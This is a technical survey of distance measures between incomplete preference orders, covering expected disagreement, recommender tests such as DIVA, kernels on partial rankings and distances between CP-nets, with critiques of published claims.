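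Dezert and colleagues compare their belief method with a brute-force average over all completions, including those with ties. For the records "c above a" and "a above b", the belief method gives 0.82 and the average gives 0.70. They conclude that the records are more dissimilar than similar because both numbers are above 0.5. A variant that first reduces each pair's belief to a single number gives 0.48, which would reverse that conclusion. But the 0.5 threshold has little meaning here. On linear orders, all these distances equal the square root of the share of reversed pairs, so a distance of 0.5 means that only a quarter of the pairs are reversed, and reversing half of them gives 0.71. For the same two records, the expected disagreement is 16/9 pairs out of three, or 59%, somewhat more than the 50% expected between random rankings.

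They also state that their distance on complete orders meets all of Kemeny's axioms, and that Kemeny's distance is therefore not unique. But their distance fails additivity, which is one of those axioms. On the path from abc through bac to bca, their unscaled distances add up to 5.66, but the direct distance is 4.

### Preferences between lotteries

Two people can rank all sure outcomes the same way and still choose differently under risk. Ha and Haddawy extend their measure to this case by drawing two lotteries instead of two items. A person prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

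Suppose two people agree on which of three outcomes is worst, middle and best. We can scale their utilities to (0, α, 1) and (0, β, 1), so α and β measure how good each person finds the middle outcome. The chance that they disagree about two random lotteries is

|α − β|/3.

To see why, compare the probabilities in the second lottery with those in the first. The three changes add to zero, so one has the opposite sign from the other two. By symmetry, each outcome has the change with the opposite sign a third of the time. If that outcome is the best or the worst, the two people agree. For example, when the best outcome becomes more likely and the other two less likely, both people prefer the second lottery.

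They can disagree only if the odd one out is the middle outcome, so that one lottery can be turned into the other by moving probability from the middle to both ends. Let s be the share of the moved probability that goes to the best outcome. The first person likes the move if s is greater than α, and the second likes it if s is greater than β, so they disagree exactly when s lies between α and β. The likelihood of a move depends only on how much probability it shifts, not on s, so every value of s from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of a disagreement is |α − β| in this third of cases and zero in the rest.

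Ha and Haddawy's 1998 example uses the utilities (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 3), which scale to α = 1/2 and β = 2/3. The distance is therefore 1/18, not the 1/9 they printed.

When a person's answers are incomplete, they leave a range of possible utility functions, and we draw from that range as we draw from the completions of an order. If we know only that two people rank the three outcomes the same way, and we draw α and β evenly between 0 and 1, the average distance is 1/9, so two identical incomplete records are again a positive distance apart.

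### A test on attitudes to risk

Ha and colleagues applied the lottery version to data that John Miyamoto and Stephen Eraker had collected from 44 students at the University of Michigan, 38 of whom gave usable answers. A typical question offered a 50% chance of living one more year in good health and a 50% chance of living ten. Students said how many guaranteed years they would find equally good. Each student answered 42 such questions, four times each.

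For 35 of the 38 students, no utility function fitted the student's averaged answers. For each of these students, the program added answers one by one in random order for as long as some utility function still fitted. It then took random walks through the utility functions that remained, requiring only that longer survival be at least as good as shorter, and averaged the distances over 1,000 rounds. This method could compare two students even when it had kept different answers for each.

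Drawing utility functions evenly is a stronger assumption than it seems. The researchers divided 36 years into steps of an eighth of a year. With no answers, an evenly drawn increasing utility function would give 18 years a value of 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. Nearly all such functions are close to a straight line, which describes someone indifferent to risk. With steps of a whole year, the standard deviation would be 0.08. So the step size, which has nothing to do with the students, affects the distances between them wherever their answers leave their utilities uncertain.

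To check the results, Ha and Haddawy gave each student a score for attitude to risk. If a student valued a gamble between 1 and 10 years as much as 4 years for certain, that answer counted as (4 − 1)/(10 − 1), or a third, and the student's score was the average over all 42 questions. A score below 0.5 means aversion to risk. The students' scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.75, with an average of 0.45. For every student X and every two others, Y and Z, Ha and Haddawy then compared which of the two was closer to X by expected disagreement with which was closer by risk score. The answers matched in 72% to 80% of cases, depending on how long the random walks ran.

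The paper compares this with about 33% for a random distance, but the correct baseline is 50%. There are only two possible answers, Y or Z, so a distance unrelated to risk would pick the right one half the time. One third would be correct if the question were which of the three pairs in a triple is the closest. A match rate of 72% to 80% is still clearly better than chance, but by less than the paper suggests. The 50,616 ordered triples also come from only 38 people. And since the distances and the risk scores come from the same answers, the test shows that the distance preserves what the students said about risk but doesn't show that it predicts anything new about them.

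### A film recommender

*The Decision-Theoretic Interactive Video Advisor* (Nguyen and Haddawy, 2013) tests the measure in practice with DIVA, a film recommender first presented in 1999. A new user names a few films for each of three lists, "like", "OK" and "dislike", and DIVA treats every film on a higher list as better than every film on a lower one. It samples complete preference orders consistent with these lists and finds the stored user with the smallest expected disagreement with the new user. It then picks the sampled order closest to that stored user's preferences. The recommendations therefore respect everything the new user said, and the stored user only influences how DIVA fills the gaps.

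Nguyen and Haddawy took 500 users from EachMovie, a public collection of 2.8 million film ratings. Each had rated at least 20 films, and the average was about 70. Ten of them served as test users. Nguyen and Haddawy gave DIVA each test user's "OK" and "dislike" lists and three liked films, and it had to find the other liked films. They ran the same test on GroupLens, which used the original ratings and Pearson's correlation over shared films. *Precision* is the share of recommended films that the user liked, and *recall* is the share of liked films that the system recommended.

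| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DIVA, 10 completions, 50 steps for each | 80% | 38% |
| DIVA, 30 completions, 100 steps for each | 86% | 40% |
| GroupLens | 65% | 35% |

Using more completions or more steps than in the second row made hardly any difference. Recall was low for both systems by design, because each list held only a sixth as many films as the user had rated.

Nguyen and Haddawy attribute DIVA's advantage to how it treats users with few films in common. Among the closest matches, they found that DIVA counted two users as similar only if they agreed on a reasonably large set of films. The formula for single pairs explains this. Each pair of films that one user has left open adds a substantial chance of conflict, so the total stays well above zero when two users agree on only two or three films, even though their correlation can be perfect.

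That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the two systems differed in more than their distance. DIVA relied on the one closest user, while GroupLens used a weighted average of all users. This version of GroupLens also lacked the later correction for small overlaps, which addresses the same fault. The experiment also had only ten test users. If both systems give a user lists of equal length, any gain in that user's precision is matched by the same proportional gain in recall. Yet DIVA's average precision was about a third higher than that of GroupLens, and its average recall only a seventh higher, so the gains must have been uneven across the ten users.

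DIVA also did not come close to sampling completions evenly. It compared users on up to about 100 films, for which n³ is a million, but took at most 150 steps for each completion. Each step reverses at most one pair, while two random rankings of 100 films differ on 2,475 pairs on average. The sampled completions must therefore have stayed close to the chain's starting point, so the test mostly evaluated a rough approximation rather than the expected disagreement itself. Since DIVA's records consisted of buckets and unrated films, an exact calculation would have been possible and would have taken less computation.

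## Should two identical incomplete records be at distance zero?

Two users with identical incomplete records can still disagree about the pairs that the records leave out. The expected disagreement therefore puts them at a positive distance, whereas any metric would put them at zero. In their 1998 workshop report, Ha and colleagues called the measure a metric on partial orders, but a formula in the same report implies that it isn't one. For a pair that neither user has ranked, the formula gives the fraction of all combinations of completions that conflict on the pair, which is more than zero even when the two records are identical.

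When Ha and Haddawy corrected the claim later that year, they called the positive distance desirable if the orders belong to two different users, "since the complete preference orders for the two may actually differ". Nguyen and Haddawy gave the same reason in 1999, as did Ha and colleagues in 2001. In 2003, Ha and Haddawy added that if we know nothing about two people's preferences, "we would not want to say that their preferences are the same".

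### The argument for a positive distance

None of these papers develops the argument further, but it needs three premises.

1. An unranked pair is missing information. The user ranks the two items, and the record doesn't show how.
2. The distance should measure how much the users' full preferences disagree.
3. The missing parts of the two users' preferences vary independently.

If all three hold, two users with the same gaps will sometimes disagree about an unrecorded pair. The number of pairs they disagree about can't be negative, so its average is above zero. Setting the distance to zero would treat missing data as evidence of agreement.

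This matters for recommenders because they always have some new accounts. The penalty measure with p = 1/2 puts an empty account at an average distance from users with full rankings, but at distance zero from any other empty account. A new user's closest match would then be another new user, who has no recorded preferences to base recommendations on.

### Gaps that record a judgment

Ben has thought about films b and c and can't compare them. Suppose his friend Jonas has also seen both and can't compare them either, and both men put a first. They would give the same answer about any pair. The expected disagreement between them is still half a pair, because calculating it involves drawing a ranking of b and c for each man, when neither has one. The same error occurs with two people who, like Anna, are indifferent between b and c, if their records leave out the tie.

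The argument for a nonzero distance, that the users' complete preferences may differ, does not apply to people who have no complete preferences. Ha and Haddawy's 1998 paper obscures this exception because it uses "not specified" and "incomparable" as two names for the same relation, so a gap in the record looks the same as a considered judgment that two options are incomparable.

If Ben and Jonas each had to watch b or c tonight, one might pick the documentary and the other the farce. This would show only that their preferences don't settle the choice, not that their preferences differ, since two people who are both indifferent might also pick different films.

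Recording incomparable, tied and unknown pairs separately, as Pini and colleagues propose, avoids the problem. A program can then add nothing to the distance for a pair that both users judged incomparable or both judged tied, and average over the possible rankings only for unknown pairs. With most existing records, the analyst has to judge which kind of gap is more common. Nearly all the gaps are missing information in a film database where users have rated 70 of 1,600 films, but none are in a survey that asked about every pair and accepted "I can't compare these" as an answer.

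### Comparing records instead of people

Some tasks concern the records themselves. A program that looks for duplicate files should rank an exact copy first. Expected disagreement can fail to do so, because it puts the record "a above b" closer to the full ranking acb than to its own copy. A program that saves a record only when it has changed needs identical records to be at distance zero.

If two identical incomplete records come from the same person, their distance should be zero even when it is meant to measure disagreement between full preferences. The person's preferences over the unranked pairs are the same in both records, provided they haven't changed their mind. Drawing the two completions independently is therefore wrong here, because it treats the records as if they came from two different people.

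The same reasoning covers two different records of one person. Suppose a user says on Monday that a is above b, and on Tuesday that b is above c. Both answers fit the ranking abc, so they give no sign of a change of mind, and the nearest-completion distance between the records is correctly zero. If the records conflict, this distance is the smallest number of pairs that the person must have reversed between Monday and Tuesday. The nearest-completion distance is a poor measure between two people because it puts an empty record at zero from everyone, but an empty record is compatible with anything the same person says later.

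Ha and Haddawy themselves use a minimum when they want to know whether preferences fit a description. In 2003, they reported a project in which Haddawy and colleagues trained a neural network to learn people's preferences between flights, starting from general assumptions that might not hold for everyone. The researchers measured how far a person departed from these assumptions as the distance from that person's order to the nearest order that met them all. Someone who met the assumptions scored zero, whereas the average distance to all the orders that met them would have been positive.

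Ha and Haddawy tested seven artificial preference orders with scores from 0.05 to 0.92. The network predicted preferences almost as well at 0.24 as at 0.05, and its performance fell most sharply around 0.3 to 0.35, especially when it had few training examples. They take the orderly decline as support for their distance, since a poor measure would have produced more erratic results. This support is weak, because any distance that ranked the seven orders roughly the same way would have produced a similar decline.

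### What shared tastes do to the gaps

Ha and Haddawy devised their distance for a case-based method that fills gaps in a user's preferences from the record of a similar user. The method relies on the observation, which Ha and colleagues take from market research, that people form clusters according to taste, so two people who agree on the known pairs probably agree on others too. Yet the distance used to find the similar user treats all completions as equally likely, which assumes that the known answers give no evidence about the unknown ones beyond what transitivity implies.

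This is mostly a fault in the choice of probabilities, not in the assumption of independence. Suppose 40% of people rank three films abc, 40% rank them cba, and 5% hold each of the other four orders. Of those who put a above b, 80% hold abc, 10% hold acb and 10% hold cab. Two people drawn independently from this group disagree on 0.5 pairs of films on average, compared with 8/9 if the three orders were equally likely.

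In this population, two people who have answered nothing disagree on an average of 1.5 pairs out of three, exactly as with uniform completions. Shared tastes reduce the average disagreement once two people have given the same answers, but empty records contain no answers.

Independence can fail in several ways. Two sisters who watch films together may have similar tastes for reasons that their records don't show. More generally, independence fails when the analyst doesn't know how popular the films are. Suppose the share of people who prefer b to c is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The chance that two users disagree about b and c is then 1/3 instead of 1/2, because the unknown share is the same for both. If almost everyone prefers b to c, for example, both users probably do.

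Missing ratings can also be evidence of preferences. People tend to watch films they expect to like, so two users who have both left a film unrated may both expect to dislike it. If a user ranks an unrated film below a typical rated one 80% of the time, two such users disagree about the pair with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, again less than 1/2.

All of these effects reduce the self-distance without making it zero. It would be zero only if everyone with a given record had the same full ranking, or if the two users were certain to have the same one. The independence assumption therefore affects the size of the distance more than whether it should be positive.

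Improving the estimate requires better probabilities for the completions. *Antithetic and Monte Carlo kernel estimators for partial rankings* (Lomeli, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) compares partial rankings by averaging over completions whose probabilities can differ. A program can draw completions by any convenient method, then weight each one to correct for how often the method draws it. For a film recommender, the probabilities could come from users who have rated many films. Ha and Haddawy preferred to use outside knowledge only to rule out completions, but knowledge about clusters usually just makes some completions more likely than others.

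### A charge for pairs that neither order ranks

A simpler way to get a positive self-distance is to add a fixed amount for each pair that both users leave unranked. Eric Malmi, Nikolaj Tatti and Aristides Gionis do this in *Beyond Rankings*, a 2015 paper about directed acyclic graphs, which are sets of arrows between items that never form a cycle. Every partial order is such a graph if an arrow from a to b means "a above b". Like the penalty measure, their measure adds 1 for a reversed pair and p for a pair that only one graph ranks. It also adds q for a pair that neither ranks.

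When q is above zero, any graph with an unranked pair is at a positive distance from an identical copy. Malmi, Tatti and Gionis prove a relaxed triangle inequality, in which the distance between two graphs is at most a constant times the length of any route between them through other graphs.

We can find the smallest such constant by checking one pair at a time. Only two kinds of detour can be shorter than the direct route:

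- going from "a above b" to "b above a" through an unranked pair, which costs 2p instead of 1;
- going from an unranked pair to an unranked pair through a ranking, which costs 2p instead of q.

Every other detour contains a step that costs as much as the direct route. So for any three graphs x, y and z,

d(x, z) ≤ c · [d(x, y) + d(y, z)], where c is the largest of 1, 1/(2p) and q/(2p).

If p is at least 1/2 and q is at most 2p, which includes every case where q is at most p, then c is 1 and the exact triangle inequality holds. The relaxed version is needed only outside this range, as when p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, which makes c 2.5. When the exact inequality holds, the measure supports the same search shortcuts and consensus guarantees as a metric, since neither depends on self-distances.

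The limit q ≤ p also ensures that no order is closer to another order than to its own copy, because replacing an unranked pair with a ranking changes the pair's penalty from q to p. A partial metric further requires q ≤ 2p − 1. Its triangle inequality subtracts the self-distance of the middle order, so the detour between opposite rankings through an unranked pair has length 2p − q, which must be at least 1. If p is 1/2, q must therefore be 0, while if p is 1, q can be as high as 1.

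The right value of q depends on what the gaps mean. Suppose that a share s of the unranked pairs hide a ranking, and that in all other cases the user can't compare the items. Suppose also that a ranking and incomparability count as half a disagreement, as in Bogart's distance. For a pair that neither user ranks, both hide a ranking with probability s², and they then disagree half the time. With probability 2s(1 − s), only one of them hides a ranking, which counts as half a disagreement. The average is

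q = s²/2 + s(1 − s) = s − s²/2.

The value of q is 0 if every gap is a judgment, 3/8 if half the gaps are judgments and half are missing information, and 1/2 if every gap is missing information. The same calculation gives p = 1/2 in every case, so q never exceeds p.

With p = q = 1/2, the measure treats each unranked pair as a separate coin toss. The record "a above b" on three films is then at distance 1 from its own copy, close to the expected disagreement of 8/9. The two values differ slightly because separate coin tosses ignore what the ranked pair implies about the others, and can even produce a cycle. But a program can compute the measure by counting pairs, without sampling completions.

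### Subtracting the self-distances

The partial metrics described earlier suggest a repair for anyone who wants identical records at zero. If E is the expected disagreement, we double the distance between two records and subtract both self-distances:

C(A, B) = 2E(A, B) − E(A, A) − E(B, B).

For each pair of items, let x be the share of A's completions that put the first item above the second, and y the share of B's. Splitting E into difference and uncertainty, as before, gives

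C(A, B) = Σ 2(x − y)², summed over all pairs.

C cancels the uncertainty and leaves only the difference. Between linear orders, C is the Kemeny distance. Between the record "a above b" and its completions, C is 4/9 for acb and 10/9 for abc and cab. The closest completion is still acb, but an exact copy of the record is now closer, at 0.

C violates the triangle inequality because E is not a partial metric. With two items, the empty record is at distance 1/2 from each of the two rankings, but the rankings are at distance 2 from each other. The square root of C is a metric, since it is √2 times the Euclidean distance between the two lists of shares. This distance is positive for different records because the shares determine the record, since a record puts a above b exactly when all its completions do.

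The repair also brings the distance between two empty records back to zero, which Ha and Haddawy wanted to avoid, because both records have a share of 1/2 for every pair. It also puts the empty record too close to everyone else. With ten films, C is 22.5 between an empty record and any linear order, but averages 45 between two random linear orders. A candidate with a full ranking is closer to the user than an empty record only if it reverses at most 11 of the user's 45 pairs, which is true of only about 2% of all rankings. Taking the square root doesn't change which candidate is closest.

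### Kernels on partial rankings

Machine learning researchers reached the same formulas by studying kernels. A *kernel* measures the similarity of two objects by turning each into a list of numbers, called features, and adding up the products of their matching features. Many standard methods for clustering and classification need only these similarities. Jiao and Vert proved in *The Kendall and Mallows Kernels for Permutations* that Kendall's tau is a kernel. Each pair of items gives one feature, which is positive if the first item ranks above the second and negative if it ranks below.

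For partial rankings, Jiao and Vert average tau over all combinations of completions. With n items, the result is

k(A, B) = 1 − 2E(A, B)/[n(n − 1)/2],

which is the expected disagreement on a reversed scale. The record "a above b" therefore has a similarity of 11/27 to itself and 15/27 to acb. An empty record has a similarity of zero to every record, including its own copy, because all its features are zero.

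Kernels don't have to give every object the same similarity to itself, so nobody treats this as a defect in a kernel. Methods that need distances calculate k(A, A) + k(B, B) − 2k(A, B), the squared Euclidean distance between the features, which is C apart from a constant factor. Someone who clusters users with this kernel has therefore subtracted the self-distances, perhaps without intending to. Empty records all lie at the point where every feature is zero, so they join the cluster whose centre is closest to that point. This tends to be the cluster whose members disagree most, because opposite preferences cancel out in the centre.

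One could also divide k(A, B) by the square root of k(A, A) · k(B, B). Every record that ranks something then has a similarity of 1 to itself, and "a above b" has a similarity of 0.87 to acb. For an empty record the formula gives 0/0, so the analyst still has to decide how similar two empty records are.

For some common records, a program can compute the average in Jiao and Vert's kernel exactly, without sampling. One case is when two users have each ranked some of the films without ties and said nothing about the others. If they ranked k and m films, the computation takes on the order of k log k + m log m steps. The same is true of two top k lists over a fixed set of items.

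Lomeli and colleagues represent a partial ranking by the average of its completions' features. They also use the Mallows kernel, exp(−νK), where K is the Kendall distance and ν sets how quickly similarity falls as K grows. This kernel can distinguish cases that C can't. Suppose we know that one user's ranking is either abc or cba, with equal probability, and we know nothing about another user's ranking. Each pair has a share of 1/2 for both, so C between the two users is zero. The Mallows kernel distinguishes them because it uses the whole ranking instead of one pair at a time.

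The Mallows average usually requires sampling, and Lomeli and colleagues make this more efficient by pairing each sampled completion with the completion farthest from it. For top k lists, the Kendall distances from these two completions to any third completion of the same list add up to (n − k)(n − k − 1)/2, so one pair gives the exact self-distance. If two users have the same top three out of ten films, their completions differ on 21/2 = 10.5 pairs on average. The method doesn't work for every partial order. With "a above b", the completion farthest from abc is cab and vice versa, so acb is never chosen as a match.

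### Full and sparse candidates

The choice of self-distance affects which users a recommender treats as similar. Suppose a new user has ranked five films in the order abcde and has not ranked five others, and the recommender compares this user with three candidates. The first has exactly the same record. The second has ranked all ten films, with b first and a second, c and the five other films in the middle, and e ninth and d last. This ranking reverses two of the ten pairs the new user has ranked (a and b, d and e). The third has an empty record.

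| Measure | Exact copy | Full ranking, two pairs reversed | Empty record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty p = 1/2, q = 0 | 0 | 19.5 | 5 |
| Penalty p = q = 1/2 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 22.5 |
| Expected disagreement E | 14.7 | 14.5 | 22.5 |
| Self-distances subtracted, C | 0 | 14.3 | 7.8 |

The two measures that put identical records at zero also place the empty record closer to the new user than a candidate who agrees with that user on eight of the ten known pairs, which is a serious fault in a recommender. With p = 1/2 and q = 0, the empty record does well because the measure adds nothing for the 35 pairs that neither user ranks, whereas it adds a penalty for each of those pairs when the candidate has a full ranking.

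The expected disagreement has the opposite bias. It puts the full ranking slightly ahead of the exact copy, although the copy contradicts nothing the new user has said. The measure averages over the completions of a candidate's record, so an incomplete record can never rank ahead of its own best completion. In a large database, full rankings are more likely to come first, particularly those with the new user's unrated films in the middle.

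This bias can be useful for recommendations. DIVA, the film recommender, uses the closest stored user to fill in a new user's gaps, and a candidate with the same gaps can't fill them. The bias is harmful for finding groups of like-minded users, because people who rate many films become everyone's neighbours, while people who rate few have no close neighbours. The full ranking also leads by only 0.2 pairs, assuming all completions are equally likely. If people with the same answers tended even slightly to agree on other films, the copy would come first.

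With p = q = 1/2, the copy is closest, followed by the full ranking and then the empty record. Every pair that the new user hasn't ranked adds 1/2 to every candidate's distance, so ranking more of those pairs doesn't move a candidate closer or farther away. Candidates get closer only by agreeing on pairs that the new user has ranked. Of the four measures, this one best fits a search for like-minded users. A recommender would also have to check that the closest candidate has ranked films that the new user hasn't.

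### Reporting a range

In their workshop report, Ha and colleagues suggested giving the smallest and largest possible distances instead of the expected disagreement. The smallest is the nearest-completion distance, and the largest is the greatest Kendall distance between any completion of one record and any completion of the other. Unlike the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance covers the worst case even when both records are incomplete.

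For two identical records, the range of possible distances always starts at zero, because the users may have the same full ranking. With three films, it runs from 0 to 2 if both records contain only "a above b", and from 0 to 3 if both are empty. The range shows that the records allow complete agreement but don't establish it. Using the range doesn't require assuming that completions are equally likely or independent, which is the most doubtful premise of the argument for a positive average.

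A search still needs a rule for comparing ranges, and Ha and colleagues offer three. Under the conservative rule, one candidate is closer only if its largest distance is below the other's smallest. The optimistic rule compares the smallest distances, and the pessimistic rule compares the largest. The ranges for the new user who ranked five of ten films are as follows.

| Candidate | Smallest | Largest |
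|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | 35 |
| Full ranking, two pairs reversed | 2 | 27 |
| Empty record | 0 | 45 |

The conservative rule can't separate any of these candidates. The optimistic rule is biased towards sparse records, since it puts the empty record level with the exact copy. The pessimistic rule puts the full ranking first, so it is biased towards full records.

The conservative rule works better when there are few gaps. Carla's record is 0 to 1 from Dora's abc and 2 to 3 from Emil's bca, so Carla is closer to Dora whatever she thinks of b and c. But the rule is stricter than it needs to be, because it allows the user's hidden ranking to differ between the two comparisons. The record "a above b" is 0 to 2 from abc and 1 to 3 from bac. These ranges overlap, yet abc is exactly one pair closer for each of the record's three completions, since the two candidates differ only on a and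 b. It is better to calculate the range of the difference between the two distances, using the same hidden ranking for both.

The exact ends of a range can be hard to find, so Ha and Haddawy propose taking the smallest and largest distances in a large random sample. This works badly for long lists because extreme distances are very rare. For two empty records of 100 films, the true range is 0 to 4,950, but a sample of 1,000 pairs of completions would typically run from about 1,930 to 3,020.

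A sample is better suited to estimating a range that contains, say, 90% of the distances. For the two empty records, that range is roughly 2,200 to 2,750. It is more informative than 0 to 4,950, but like the average, it depends on how likely each completion is and on whether the two users' missing preferences are independent.

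## Preferences over many features: distances between CP-nets

People often choose between options that combine several features, such as cars, flights or meals. Each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations, so ten features give 1,024, too many to rank one by one. But many people can say that they prefer red wine to white if the meal includes meat. A *CP-net*, or conditional preference network, is a collection of such statements. Each statement ranks the values of one feature, sometimes depending on other features, and applies when everything else is equal. *CP-nets* (Boutilier et al., 2004) illustrates the idea with a diner whose choice of wine depends on the soup.

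### From statements to an order

Suppose a meal consists of meat or fish with red or white wine. Kira makes three statements:

- she prefers meat to fish;
- with meat, she prefers red wine to white;
- with fish, she prefers white wine to red.

Each statement ranks meals that differ in a single feature. The first, for example, puts meat with red above fish with red, and meat with white above fish with white. By transitivity, the three statements give a linear order: meat with red, meat with white, fish with white, fish with red.

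Leo prefers meat to fish and red wine to white, whatever else is in the meal. Meat with red is his best meal and fish with white is his worst. But his statements don't rank meat with white against fish with red, because each has one feature he likes and one he doesn't. They give a partial order with five ranked pairs and one unranked.

The order a CP-net induces can be exponentially larger than the set of statements that defines it. Ten unconditional statements, one for each of ten binary features, cover 1,024 combinations, which form 523,776 pairs. Such a net ranks a pair only if one combination is at least as good as the other on every feature. In a ranked pair, each feature has its better value in both combinations, in neither, or only in the higher-ranked one. That gives 3¹⁰ possibilities, minus the 2¹⁰ in which the combinations are identical, so the net ranks 58,025 pairs, or 11%.

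Leo's net is probably missing information about the unranked pair, since he may know whether the dish or the wine matters more to him. Other nets have pairs that would stay unranked whatever we asked the person. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) uses a CP-net to represent a man's judgments about cutting in line, at an airport and elsewhere. The net never ranks an outcome at the airport against one elsewhere, because they belong to different scenarios.

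### The distance between two induced orders

*Interest-Matching Comparisons using CP-nets* (Wicker, 2006) compares users' CP-nets by Bogart's distance between the orders they induce, to help users of online social networks find people with similar interests. *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) instead uses the penalty measure with 1/2 ≤ p < 1. The triangle inequality requires p to be at least 1/2, and the paper excludes p = 1 so that each net has only one farthest net, its exact opposite.

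Kira and Leo rank one pair, the two fish meals, in opposite orders, and only Kira ranks meat with white against fish with red. Their distance is therefore 1 + p. Loreggia and colleagues divide this by the number of pairs that at least one net ranks, which is six here, so the result is 0.25 if p is 1/2.

Two people who both make Leo's statements are at distance zero, even though one may care more about the dish and the other about the wine. The same is true of other identical incomplete records.

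Computing this distance from the full orders quickly becomes impractical. For two nets with nine features, it took Loreggia and colleagues about 33 seconds. Two nets are at distance zero exactly when they induce the same order. Loreggia and colleagues cite a proof by Santhanam and colleagues that deciding this is NP-complete, and state that no program can even test for distance zero in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The definition guarantees distinguishability of non-identicals, meaning a positive distance between different orders, but if P ≠ NP, no fast program can always tell whether two nets' orders differ.

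This result can't hold for the nets that the paper assumes, in which the dependencies between features form no cycle and every stated condition makes a difference. If each statement also ranks all the values of its feature, the net directly ranks any two combinations that differ in one feature. The order therefore determines every statement, so two nets induce the same order only if their statements are the same, which a program can check by comparing them. Measuring distances above zero is harder, because it can be hard to tell whether a net ranks two combinations that differ in several features.

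### Turning each net into a linear order

To avoid this difficulty, Loreggia and colleagues replace each partial order with one of its completions. Both nets must fit a shared feature order, in which each feature comes after any features its statements depend on.

1. Sort the combinations by the first feature, with the preferred value on top.
2. Within each group, sort by the next feature, using the statement that applies there.
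3. Continue to the last feature, then count the pairs that the two linear orders reverse and divide by the number of pairs.

With the dish first, Kira's linear order is the one she already had. Leo's is meat with red, meat with white, fish with red, fish with white. The two orders disagree on one of six pairs, so this *shared-order distance* is 0.17.

A program can count the reversed pairs without writing out the orders. Suppose there are n features, and the nets differ in one statement about a feature that has f features after it and depends on r others. That difference reverses 2ⁿ⁻¹⁺ᶠ⁻ʳ pairs between the two linear orders. For Kira and Leo, this gives 2²⁻¹⁺⁰⁻¹ = 1. If the two nets have different conditions for a feature, the program splits their statements until the conditions match before counting.

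Two different orders can share a completion, and their distance here would then be zero. This could happen with two nets if one net's order contained all the other's ranked pairs and more.

Loreggia and colleagues argue that if two different CP-nets share a feature order, their linear orders must differ. If the nets have the same dependencies but differ in a statement, they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. If only one net has a certain dependency, that dependency changes a preference in some context, so the nets again rank some pair in opposite ways. Each linear order preserves every ranking in its net, so the linear orders also disagree on that pair.

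The conclusion is right, but the reasoning works for any two nets without cycles, whether or not they share a feature order. It does require a preference on every feature. Suppose Noor has said only that she prefers meat to fish. Leo's order contains both of her ranked pairs. If a program fills her gap by putting red first, her linear order is the same as Leo's and the distance between the two orders is zero.

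The feature order also affects the size of the distance. Mia prefers meat to fish and white wine to red, so she and Leo disagree only about wine. Their shared-order distance is 0.33 with the dish first and 0.67 with the wine first, while the exact distance is 0.5 (with p = 1/2). For two nets with ten unconditional features that disagree about one of them, the exact distance is about 0.25, but the shared-order distance ranges from 0.001 to 0.5, depending on where that feature comes in the order. The feature order therefore determines which features count most, even though neither person has said which matter more to them.

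### Counting without a shared feature order

Loreggia and colleagues' other substitute doesn't require the CP-nets to share a feature order. It gives each differing statement the weight 2ⁿ⁻¹⁻ʳ⁺ˢ, where s is the number of features that depend directly on the statement's feature, then adds the weights and divides by the largest possible total. They say that this *statement-weight distance* is also a metric but omit the proof, and the three diners are a counterexample.

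| Diners | Exact distance, p = 1/2 | Shared-order, dish first | Statement-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo and Kira | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Kira and Mia | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Leo and Mia | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

In the last column, going through Kira gives 0.33, which is less than the direct distance of 0.5. Leo's and Mia's nets have no conditions, so wine accounts for half the total weight. In a comparison with Kira, wine depends on the dish, and the same disagreement about wine counts for less. (The paper's formula for the largest total counts each feature once instead of each statement. That would give 0.2 for each step, and the inequality would still fail.)

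Loreggia and colleagues tested both substitutes on randomly generated nets with two to nine features, and report that the average error was never more than 10%. But their error formula keeps the sign of each error, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. In a more informative test, they used each substitute to decide which of two nets was closer to a third. For nets with a shared feature order, the shared-order distance was wrong about 9% of the time and the statement-weight distance about 13%. With nine features, both took about 27 milliseconds to compute, roughly a thousandth of the time for the exact distance.

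### An earlier shortcut

Wicker and Doyle (2008), in *Comparing Preferences Expressed by CP-networks*, published a tractable distance between CP-nets ten years before Loreggia and colleagues, who believed they were the first to define one. Wicker and Doyle's distance compares the nets only on pairs of combinations that differ in one feature. A program can compute it in polynomial time if the number of conditions per feature is limited.

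In their example, one net has the same form as Kira's, and the other ranks fish above meat and white wine above red. The nets order three of the four one-feature pairs oppositely, so Wicker and Doyle's distance is 3. The distance between the full orders is 9, but this counts each reversal twice, as Kemeny and Bogart do. On the same scale, Wicker and Doyle's distance is 6.

Matching people requires only that the shortcut put candidates in the right order. Wicker and Doyle state that if one candidate is at least as close as another by the full orders, the same is true by the shortcut. Their claim fails with three features. Suppose Kira also wants cake after meat and fruit after fish. Owen shares her preference for meat but always wants the opposite wine and dessert. Petra prefers fish but agrees with Kira about what goes with each dish. Owen reverses 10 of Kira's ranked pairs and Petra reverses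 16, so Owen is closer. On one-feature pairs, Owen reverses 8 and Petra only 4, so Petra is closer by the shortcut. The shortcut doesn't reflect how much a preference about the dish affects comparisons between meals that also differ in other ways.

### CPMetric

In *CPMETRIC*, Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to estimate the exact distance between two CP-nets. Each of two encoders takes one CP-net, represented as a matrix of its dependencies and a list of its statements, and compresses it into a list of numbers. Further layers combine the two lists of numbers into an estimated distance. In some versions, the researchers first trained the encoders to reconstruct the CP-nets from the compressed lists.

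For each number of features from three to seven, they generated 1,000 random nets, trained on pairs from 900 of them and tested on pairs from the other 100. These are tiny samples, since there are 481,776 possible nets with four yes-or-no features and more than 5 × 10⁴⁰ with seven.

| Seven features | CPMetric | Statement-weight distance |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error, on a scale from 0 to 1 | about 0.025 | 0.037 |
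| Correct choice of the closer net | about 85% | 90% |
| Time for one such choice | 0.14 ms | 4.65 ms |

The last two rows come from *Metric Learning for Value Alignment*, a 2019 follow-up by Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues. CPMetric estimated distances more accurately but was worse at picking the closer net. Loreggia and colleagues suspect that its errors go in random directions, which matters when two candidates are almost equally close. CPMetric's design also doesn't guarantee any of the metric axioms, so even two identical nets may get a positive distance.

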